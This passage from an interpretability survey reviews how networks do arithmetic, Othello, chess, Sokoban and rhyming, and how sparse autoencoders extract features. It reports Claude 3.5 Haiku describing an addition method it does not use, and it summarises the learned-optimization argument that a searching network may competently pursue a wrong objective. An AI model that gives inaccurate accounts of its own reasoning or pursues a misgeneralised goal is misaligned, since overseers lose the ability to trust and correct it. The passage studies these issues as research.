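A simplified example with three rules shows how such neurons could solve 226 − 68. The range rule is the one from layer 24. The other two are of kinds that Nikankin and colleagues found, but the details are invented:

- The result lies between 150 and 180.
- The result ends in 8, because 6 − 8 gives 8 after borrowing.
- The result leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. (226 leaves 1 and 68 leaves 2, and 1 − 2 = −1, which is equivalent to 2.)

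Suppose each rule adds the same amount to the logit of every number that fits it.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 155 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 98 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 160 | yes | no | no | 1 |

Only 158 fits all three rules, although none of them subtracts 68 from 226. Of the other numbers from 0 to 999, 44 fit exactly two rules and 373 fit exactly one. The model's confidence in 158 depends on how much each rule adds to the logits of the numbers that fit it. If each rule adds 1, 158 is the most likely answer but has a probability of only about 1 percent. If each rule adds 5, perhaps because several neurons apply it, the probability is about 76 percent.

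Without the remainder rule, 158 would tie with 168 and 178 in this example, which suggests the model would be right about a third of the time.

### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested the heuristics by ablation. When they switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. It fell less on prompts that did not fit. The researchers say the drop was not larger because other heuristics still support the right answer and some neurons miss prompts they should respond to.

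The researchers then chose which neurons to remove for each prompt, using only the list of heuristics that the prompt fits. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved during training, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage tested. The labels therefore identify neurons that the model needs for a particular sum. The experiments don't show that the labels alone could reproduce the answers, since nobody built a calculator from the written rules and compared its output with the model's.

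The researchers expected the model to fail on sums that too few heuristics cover, but the sums it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right. However, those neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower for the sums it got wrong, so someone who knew only which rules apply could not predict these errors.

### Symbols, word problems and code

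A description of what some neurons do is more useful if it still holds when the same question is written in a different format. Llama-3-8B gets 96.9 percent of 2,520 multiplications right when they are written as Python code, 75.4 percent as symbols and 65.3 percent as word problems. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* whether the model uses different neurons for each format.

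They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those near the top of all three lists. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. They then took arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 percent of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

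Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The repair is good evidence that the same neurons control the answer in each format. It is weaker evidence about why the model failed, because these neurons write the answer, so copying their activations from a successful run comes close to copying the answer. The original fault could be in an earlier layer that processed the word problem incorrectly.

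The rules carried over less well than the neurons. On average, 30.6 percent of the shared neurons had exactly the same heuristic labels in all three formats, with a high of 53.9 percent for addition and a low of 20.1 percent for multiplication. A neuron can have several labels, though, and partial overlap was much higher, averaging 0.75 between pairs of formats on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, someone who learned a neuron's rule from symbolic sums should check it before relying on it for code.

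### Groups of neurons for each digit

Thousands of small rules might be parts of a more orderly structure. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activations depend on one column of a sum. In Llama 3 8B they found largely separate groups for units, tens and hundreds. In one test, while the model processed 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The model answered 573, with only the last digit changed. Such replacements changed only the targeted digit in 51 percent of additions for the units group, 33 percent for tens and 68.5 percent for hundreds.

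A small follow-up suggested that the heuristic neurons belong to these groups. A neuron that responds to even results was in the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. If this holds generally, "each group computes one digit" is a much shorter description than a list of 3,200 neurons. But the groups are large, together including about 60 percent of the MLP neurons in an average layer. The next section covers other researchers' descriptions of addition in terms of trigonometry or two parallel paths.

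The groups also do not handle carrying, which is an essential part of addition. When the researchers copied in a units column that should have produced a carry, the model usually changed the units digit but not the tens digit, so some other part of the model must do the carrying.

### A rule that predicts mistakes

Many models write numbers one digit at a time from left to right, so they have to choose the hundreds digit before they have written the tens and units. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that they manage this by looking one column ahead. To write the hundreds digit, the model adds the hundreds column and estimates the carry from the tens column alone. If t is the sum of the tens digits and c is the largest carry that the units column could produce, the estimated carry is one of

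⌊t/10⌋ or ⌊(t + c)/10⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the two values differ, the rule picks one at random.

For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13. The carry is 1 whatever the units do, so the rule correctly gives 4 as the first digit. For 147 + 255, they add up to 9. The carry is 0 or 1 depending on the units, and the rule has an even chance of giving 3 where the answer is 402. The rule therefore predicts trouble whenever the tens digits of two numbers add up to 9. The researchers checked this with 100 sums of each kind:

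| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral-7B, correct (%) | Gemma-2-9B, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 99 | 100 |
| Carry from units only | 236 + 125 | 100 | 99 |
| Carry from tens | 252 + 163 | 100 | 100 |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from units | 246 + 155 | 77 | 94 |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71 | 80 |

The errors occur where the rule predicts, but both models are more accurate than the rule. A model that used no information from the units column could not distinguish the last two kinds of sum. However it guessed, its accuracies on them would add up to about 100 percent, but Mistral's add up to 148 percent and Gemma's to 174 percent. Both models must therefore use some information from two columns ahead.

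Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4 percent of the time, and treat this as a ceiling. They assume that all 19 possible sums of two digits are equally likely. But 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, the most common sum, which lowers the expected accuracy to 95 percent. Gemma-2-9B got 98.8 percent of first digits right, which is higher than both figures.

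When four numbers are added, the units column can carry up to 3, so more totals in the tens column are ambiguous than in shorter sums. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds column could be 2 or 3. The rule therefore predicts that accuracy on the first digit declines as the sum gets longer. The measured accuracies of Mistral and the Gemma models followed this prediction closely until about eight numbers, then fell below it. Llama-3 writes three digits at a time, and it also failed mainly where a carry had to come from two columns beyond the digits it was writing.

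An intervention in Gemma-2-9B supports the mechanism. For the sum 347 + 231, the researchers replaced the tens group's activations with those from 347 + 482, whose tens column produces a carry. The probability of 5 as the first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8. The lookahead rule is short, a person can apply it, and it passed this test. It is close to a legible rule if people use it to predict which sums are risky rather than each answer.

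### Local rules on an Othello board

In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Othello-GPT is a transformer with 25 million weights that learned from sequences of random legal moves and predicts which moves are legal next. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but linear probes can read the state of each square from its activations.

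*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes how the network might compute the board state. One of the network's rules is that if someone plays on A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is wrong if B4 or C4 already belongs to the player. The network then takes longer to compute the right state, and rules in later layers usually correct the mistake.

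The network finds legal moves in a tidier way. In total, 1,036 patterns of discs make some move legal, and the researchers found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly. At this standard, neurons in three layers covered 75.2 percent of the patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6 percent under a looser standard that also counted neurons concerned with more than one move. Switching off such a neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 percent on average, which suggests that many parts of the network contribute to each prediction. Switching one off in the last layer raised the probability by 15 percent, so the neurons there make legal moves less probable.

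The researchers' best guess was that the network uses many independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also learned a single compact algorithm. A reader's comment on the report explains why the two are hard to tell apart. A short program could check every square for legal moves in a loop, but if a machine ran all the checks at once, an observer would see a mass of unrelated local tests. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description generates the whole list of rules. One sentence in the rules of Othello generates all 1,036 legal-move patterns. Nobody has found such a sentence for the rules that reconstruct the board, some of which are wrong in known situations.

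Othello-GPT's design may largely force it to use many simple rules. A person would update the board after each move, for up to 60 moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers and cannot feed a board state it has computed back into its early layers, so it has to combine evidence from all the moves in a few steps.

### Predicting words from short sequences

Ordinary text has no fixed set of rules, but language models can be compared with the simplest statistics of language. An n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens. A program that has counted the n-grams in a large text can predict the next token by finding which token most often followed the last few. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how closely transformers resemble such programs.

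Nguyen's rules use up to the last seven tokens of the context, and can keep each token, skip it or treat it as a wildcard, which gives 378 rules. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. That rule's top prediction matched the transformer's 79 percent of the time on simple children's stories and 68 percent of the time on Wikipedia.

Those figures depend on choosing the rule after seeing the transformer's prediction. One fixed rule, which always uses the longest recent sequence that occurs in the training data, agreed with the transformer only 56.7 percent of the time on the stories. Nguyen calls the rules a description and not an explanation, because the method gives no way to tell in advance which rule will fit. The rules therefore fail the test of predicting new cases, which is part of the standard for a legible rule.

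Later work fixed the formula in advance. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, modelled the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a word:

log p ≈ b₀ + b₁ × (log frequency of the word) + b₂ × (log 5-gram probability) + b₃ × (similarity in meaning to the context)

The researchers fitted the four constants separately for each saved copy of a model, using the same values for all words. The formula explained up to 98 percent of the variation in these log-probabilities, but only at an early stage of training when word frequency dominated the predictions. It then became less accurate, especially for the largest models, though after the first few steps of training it always explained at least half of the variation. The large models began to do better on standard tests during the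 same period in which the formula became less accurate.

Other measurements support this. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports a correlation with 5-gram scores of 0.57 for a model with 70 million weights and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that the models closest to n-gram statistics best predict how long people look at each word. They attribute the poorer fit of state-of-the-art models to the more complex statistics those models learn.

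A correlation of this kind does not show that a network contains the rule. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) looks for rules in the attention heads themselves, such as one that raises the score of "English" when "Vancouver" is followed later by "speaks". The method has to ignore MLP layers, so its descriptions of transformers that have them are approximate and incomplete.

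### Whether heuristics are all there is

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, generalises from results like those of the arithmetic and Othello studies. It proposes that a collection of heuristics is a useful model of everything a neural network computes, where a heuristic is a local, simple and interpretable function learned from the training data. On this view, networks handle new situations by combining heuristics in new ways, and if a network plans or searches, it does so using heuristics. The essay also predicts that larger models will improve mostly by learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them.

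Researchers find simple rules more easily than complex structures, so published studies will contain more of them, and the essay acknowledges this bias in its supporting evidence. A more serious problem is that the hypothesis may be compatible with any finding, and the essay concedes that it "explains too much". Every network does arithmetic in small steps, each of which is a simple function, so with no limit on the number of heuristics, someone could describe any network as a set of them.

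The author defends the hypothesis by saying that people should be able to understand the resulting description, and that this claim could turn out to be false. A commenter replied that the claim does not follow from the rest of the hypothesis, since a computer is not simple even though it is built from simple logic gates. The author answered that automated tools could interpret many of the heuristics, that people would rarely need to understand many at once, and that even a long list would be easier to interpret than the original network. These hopes are reasonable, but the author admits to inventing the essay's estimate of a thousand to a million heuristics for a single pass through a network.

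The commenter also suggested limits that would make the hypothesis testable, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others in the layers below. The author preferred to wait for more experiments before setting such limits, and accepted that the hypothesis did not yet make many concrete predictions.

Another commenter pointed to tests in which GPT-4 decoded messages whose letters had all moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model did unusually well on shifts of 13, the most common kind in online text, as expected if it had memorised rules. It also did better on small shifts than on large ones, which the commenter took as a sign of step-by-step reasoning. The author replied that heuristics could produce this pattern too, if the model has separate rules that turn *a* into *b* and *b* into *c* and can chain only a few of them. The reply shows how easily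 the hypothesis can be adjusted to fit contrary evidence, but it also gives researchers a way to test this account. If they searched a model that can decode these messages and found no separate letter rules, that would be evidence against it.

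## Networks that plan or run a general procedure

An internal strategy is a learned procedure that works across a whole task, such as a formula that gives every sum. By contrast, a heuristic such as "the result lies between 150 and 180" helps with only some sums. Some internal strategies also compare possible futures, as when a chess network might work out where two moves lead before choosing one. Researchers have found internal strategies in several networks, and in one small network they can write the strategy down as an equation. In larger networks they can show that some kind of planning takes place, but cannot yet say exactly how it works.

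### Tuned heuristics and learned search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone does not show whether a system does this. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but the only search was done by the person who designed it. Similarly, a network may act well because it searches for good actions, or because training has already tuned its heuristics to produce them.

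Hubinger and colleagues argue that search becomes more worthwhile as situations become more varied. Their toy model measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The optimization that goes into each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x

where P is the total that training supplies, N is the number of situations that each need a different response, x is what the network's own search adds when it runs, and f(x) is what training must spend to build that search. Suppose P is 1,000 and a search worth 10 bits costs 500 to build. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives 100 bits for each, and building the search gives only 60. With 1,000 situations, tuning alone gives 1 bit and the search gives 10.5. The two are equal at 50 situations. These numbers are invented, and Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions, but it shows why they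 expected search in tasks with endless variety.

Heuristics are tuned to the situations in training, while a search can look for a good action in a situation that has never come up before. This makes a searching network more capable, but also more dangerous if its objective is wrong. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. Training rewards it equally for learning to reach doors and for learning to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent might competently find its way to the furniture.

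An internal strategy need not be a search. The best-understood example does not compare any alternatives until its last step.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 5 gives 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any total of 113 or more. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

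The raw weights look like noise. The researchers applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and found that the table of starting vectors contained only six frequencies in any quantity. The rest of the network used five of them. For each frequency k, the network places a number a on a circle at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113, by storing the cosine and sine of that angle. It does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two points using a school identity:

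cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

A similar identity gives the sine. The last weights compare the result with every candidate answer c:

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. All five cosines reach 1 together only when c is the right answer.

Take 100 + 30, which is 130, or 17 after subtracting 113. If every constant αₖ is 1, the scores are:

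| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 alone would barely separate 25 from 17, because they are eight steps apart and eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn. The other frequencies separate them, and no wrong answer has a total score above 2.59.

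The formula accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70 percent. When Nanda and colleagues blocked the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a single frequency. The formula is therefore a legible rule for almost the whole network, though understanding it requires some trigonometry.

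Other networks may add differently, so knowing how one network adds is not enough to know how another does. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) credits *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) with showing that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. As its title suggests, the 2025 paper looks for one abstract algorithm behind these mechanisms.

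Modular multiplication seemed messier than addition because earlier analyses found networks using every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of transform. The usual transform suits addition, while one made for multiplication reveals a few clean frequencies. The network turns multiplication into addition by using discrete logarithms, which are exponents in wrap-around arithmetic. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3²⁺³, or 3⁵, which is 5. Before this analysis, the same weights would have counted as an opaque component.

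### Memorised answers alongside a general method

The addition network did not use trigonometry at first. It soon answered every training sum correctly but failed on most others, and it became accurate on unseen sums only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues used the formula to study the delay. They removed the five key frequencies from the logits at each stage of training and measured how much worse the network did on its training sums. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, the damage grew steadily, so the network was relying more and more on the general method, even though its ordinary loss on both seen and unseen sums barely changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network shed its memorised answers.

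Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why training shifts from one method to the other. Many training programs use weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights:

total loss = prediction loss + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

Larger logits reduce the prediction loss by making correct answers more confident, but they usually require larger weights. Training therefore favours the circuit that produces large logits from small weights. A memorising circuit has to store something for every example, while a general circuit needs nothing extra for a new one. If, for illustration, memorising took one unit of weight per example and the general method always took 1,500, memorising would need less weight with 500 examples but more with 3,000. The network still memorises first because that is quicker to learn.

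To check this, the researchers trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that the general method dominated. To produce the same logits, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the training data grew, while those using the general method did not.

The theory also predicted that grokking could run backwards. Varma and colleagues took a network that had learned to add and continued training it on a small subset of the sums. When the subset was below a certain size, the network's accuracy on other sums fell to almost zero. The strength of the weight decay did not affect this threshold, as the theory had predicted. This is a problem for overseers because further training on narrow data could replace a general method with memorised answers while the network still got all its training examples right.

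Near the critical size, the memorising and general circuits should be about equally efficient and might coexist. In 200 training runs near that size, at least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen sums, 83 percent in one case. Varma and colleagues interpret these runs as mixtures of the two circuits. The evidence is indirect, and they also suspect that some runs pass through several general circuits, each more efficient than the last. Their explanation is also incomplete, because it relies on weight decay and networks sometimes grok without it. They would not expect such a clean switch in a language model, which has many circuits of differing efficiency.

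### Looking ahead in chess

No known formula gives the best chess move, so a network that plays well must have either very good heuristics or some way to look ahead. Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2019 that a plain network would plausibly have to learn something like a search to play chess well. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built like AlphaZero. They switched off the engine's hand-written search and studied only the trained network, which chooses a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it treats each board square as a token.

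In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though the rook has not moved there yet. The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time.

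In layer 10, patching the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13. Patching the most influential of 61 other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50 percent to about 37. Jenner's group also found an attention head that carries information from the later square back to the earlier one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in that head to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5. A pass contains about 1.5 million such numbers. A probe predicted the player's next move from the activations with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

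Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it. Jenner and colleagues did not show that it compares several futures, which they would call search. They also selected puzzles where look-ahead was likely, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the analysis. Counting each player's turn as a move, Cruz found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although a probe read the seventh with low accuracy. The head that Jenner's group had found mattered a lot in some types of puzzle and much less in others. Cruz also reports that disturbing the squares of one promising line often made the network choose an alternative line. This behavior is closer to comparing possible futures, but nobody has written down the procedure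 Leela follows.

Even a complete description of the look-ahead would not always predict the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move and found 8,648 puzzles in which the network chose the correct move at an intermediate layer but a different one at the end. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. In 97 percent of the puzzles, the network's estimate of the winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it finally chose. The network usually replaced a sacrifice or a check with a quiet move.

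Sandmann's group suspected that the later layers apply a learned preference for safe play. When they pushed the activations against this preference, the network solved 71.7 percent of the dropped puzzles. But this push would make bold moves more likely in any position, and most of the solutions are bold, so the group probably located the cause less precisely than the percentage suggests. Still, Leela appears to contain both a strategy and a heuristic that sometimes overrides it.

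### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull them, so one careless move can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it no separate part for predicting the effects of its actions.

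For the agent to count as planning, the researchers required it to form plans, evaluate them by their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, these directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, as one would expect if it used the time to plan.

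To test whether the agent acts on these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent completed the level by the long route.

| Intervention | Success in layer 1 (%) | Success in layer 2 (%) | Success in layer 3 (%) |
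|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Same, with random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Same, with random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, so part of the effect may come from disturbing those squares, whatever vector is used. The probe's vectors worked much better in every comparison, which is good evidence that the agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the agent forms a tempting route and then replaces it with one that works, but they do not measure how often this happens or isolate the part that rejects the bad route.

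The procedure stops being general on large levels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a Sokoban network that failed a level 40 squares wide. Its plan faded and could not grow beyond 10 to 15 squares.

### A network that tries every assignment

A logic puzzle called 2-SAT gives a clearer example of comparing alternatives. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "A or B" and "B or not C", and the task is to say whether the letters can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Setting A to true and B and C to false satisfies these two. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on puzzles of ten clauses and up to five letters. It answered 99.76 percent of new puzzles correctly.

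The researchers conclude that the first layer reads the clauses and the second layer tests the possible assignments. The attention patterns show the reading quite directly, since the first layer brings the two halves of each clause together at one position. The patterns were not enough to explain the second layer, so the researchers had a program fit decision trees to it. They also argue that an explanation should work when its steps run in sequence, because small errors in separate steps can add up. They note that Nanda and colleagues had not run this check on the addition network.

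Five letters have only 32 possible assignments, so trying them all is practical. Fifty letters have more than a quadrillion. A known method for 2-SAT remains fast as puzzles grow, but five-letter puzzles can be solved without it. The network's procedure covers every puzzle of the size it was trained on, but is no use as a general method for 2-SAT.

### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, writes a rhyming line, it often chooses the rhyme first. The model outputs one token at a time, so it could instead choose each word as it comes and find a rhyme only at the end. The team used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influence which others (the next section explains how researchers make them).

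In one poem, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ends in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. The same kind of intervention at other positions had no effect. The researchers also inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time.

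So the model chooses a word to end the line and writes towards it. Two candidate words were active together, but the experiments do not show that the model worked out a line for each and compared the lines, as a search would. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or the tool may have missed the features.

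Not all models rhyme this way. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) patched activations between couplets with different rhymes in three families of open models. It found evidence of planning at the line break in Gemma-3 models of every size and in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to eight billion weights, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A model can write a couplet that looks the same without storing a plan at the break, if it keeps using the last word of the first line as it writes the second.

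### Two paths to 95

Haiku adds two-digit numbers using recognisable rules that together cover the whole task. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues traced two parallel paths. One works with approximate sizes, and its features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates one for "ends in 5". Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

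Neither path needs to produce the sum on its own. The estimate can be wrong by up to four and still pick out the right answer, because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart. There are only 100 pairs of last digits to memorise, and the paths never have to carry a 1. A complete set of last-digit features, combined with a good enough estimate, is a general procedure for these sums, though one of those features found alone might look like a heuristic.

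The model also uses the last-digit feature outside arithmetic exercises. The feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9.

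When asked how it had reached 95, the model answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced its computation in that conversation and found the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process that gave it no access to its own method.

### Whether the accounts of addition can both be right

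*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes that mid-sized language models place numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles, and add by rotating along it, much as the modular addition network does. The arithmetic study by Nikankin and colleagues instead found thousands of neurons with separate rules. The two studies examined largely the same models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models cannot explain why their accounts differ.

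Both accounts could still be right about the same model. A feature that is 1 for numbers ending in 5 and 0 for all others repeats every ten numbers, and anything that repeats every ten whole numbers is a sum of waves. Here the sum is

0.1 + 0.2 × [cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ + cos 4θ] + 0.1 × cos 5θ, where θ = 36° × (n − 5)

At n = 5, every cosine is 1 and the total is 1. For any other last digit, the total is 0, so this list of waves is another way to describe "ends in 5". The straight part of the helix could likewise supply Haiku's estimate of the size.

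The modular addition network shows how easily a general procedure can be mistaken for a collection of heuristics. Each of its neurons is active in regular bands, so a researcher who labelled them one by one could have published an accurate list of several hundred heuristics and missed the formula that generates them all. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied also show bands and grids, and a similar formula may generate some of these patterns. The tool used on Haiku is biased towards features that are active on few inputs, so it would tend to divide a smooth circle into separate pieces.

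The accounts disagree about how the model combines the two numbers. If it looks up pairs of last digits, disabling its entry for 6 and 9 should cause errors in sums like 36 + 59 but not in 34 + 52. If it rotates points on a circle, it has no such entry, and disabling the wave that repeats every ten numbers should disturb the last digit of nearly every sum. Researchers would have to run both interventions on the same model to find out which account is right, or whether the model uses a mix of both methods.

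## Splitting activations into features and an unexplained remainder

Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku's "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature by training a second network to rewrite the model's activity in terms of features, rather than by inspecting neurons one at a time. They then studied how those features affect one another. The simplest network of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, which gives researchers a long list of candidate features and a measure of how much the list leaves out.

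### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder writes a vector of activations, x, as a sum:

x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + e

The constant vector b and the dictionary of directions d₁ to dₘ are the same for every input. The strengths z₁ to zₘ change with the input, and nearly all are zero at any one time. The error e is the part of the activation that the other terms do not reproduce. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) ran several of the experiments in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* with a dictionary of about 16,000 directions for Google's Gemma-2-9B, about 60 of which were active at each token. The activations have fewer than 5,000 entries, so the directions have to overlap, as the superposition hypothesis proposes.

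An encoder computes the strengths:

z = σ(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a table of weights, c is a list of constants, and σ sets negative or small values to zero. The training program adjusts W, b, c and the dictionary over many activations to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where x̂ is the reconstruction (the whole sum without e) and ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared length of the error. The constant λ sets a price on activity. If it were zero, the autoencoder could use thousands of directions for every token, and nobody could read the result.

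The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. For a single feature with true strength s, along a direction of length 1, the autoencoder minimises (s − z)² + λz, where z is the strength it assigns. The minimum is at z = s − λ/2, so with s = 10 and λ = 2, it gives the feature a strength of 9. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses a variant called TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. This limits the number of active features directly, so it needs no penalty.

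Training produces a direction for each feature but doesn't name it. To name a feature, researchers read the passages in which it is most active and look at which output tokens it makes more likely. Engels and colleagues automated this by asking a language model to describe the feature from a set of passages. The language model then had to predict, from the description alone, whether the feature was active in other passages.

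The names researchers give features can still be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that sets out Anthropic's method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) checked their labels for arithmetic features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on text alone. For example, they had mistaken a "6 plus 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5, which would also be active for 7 plus 8.

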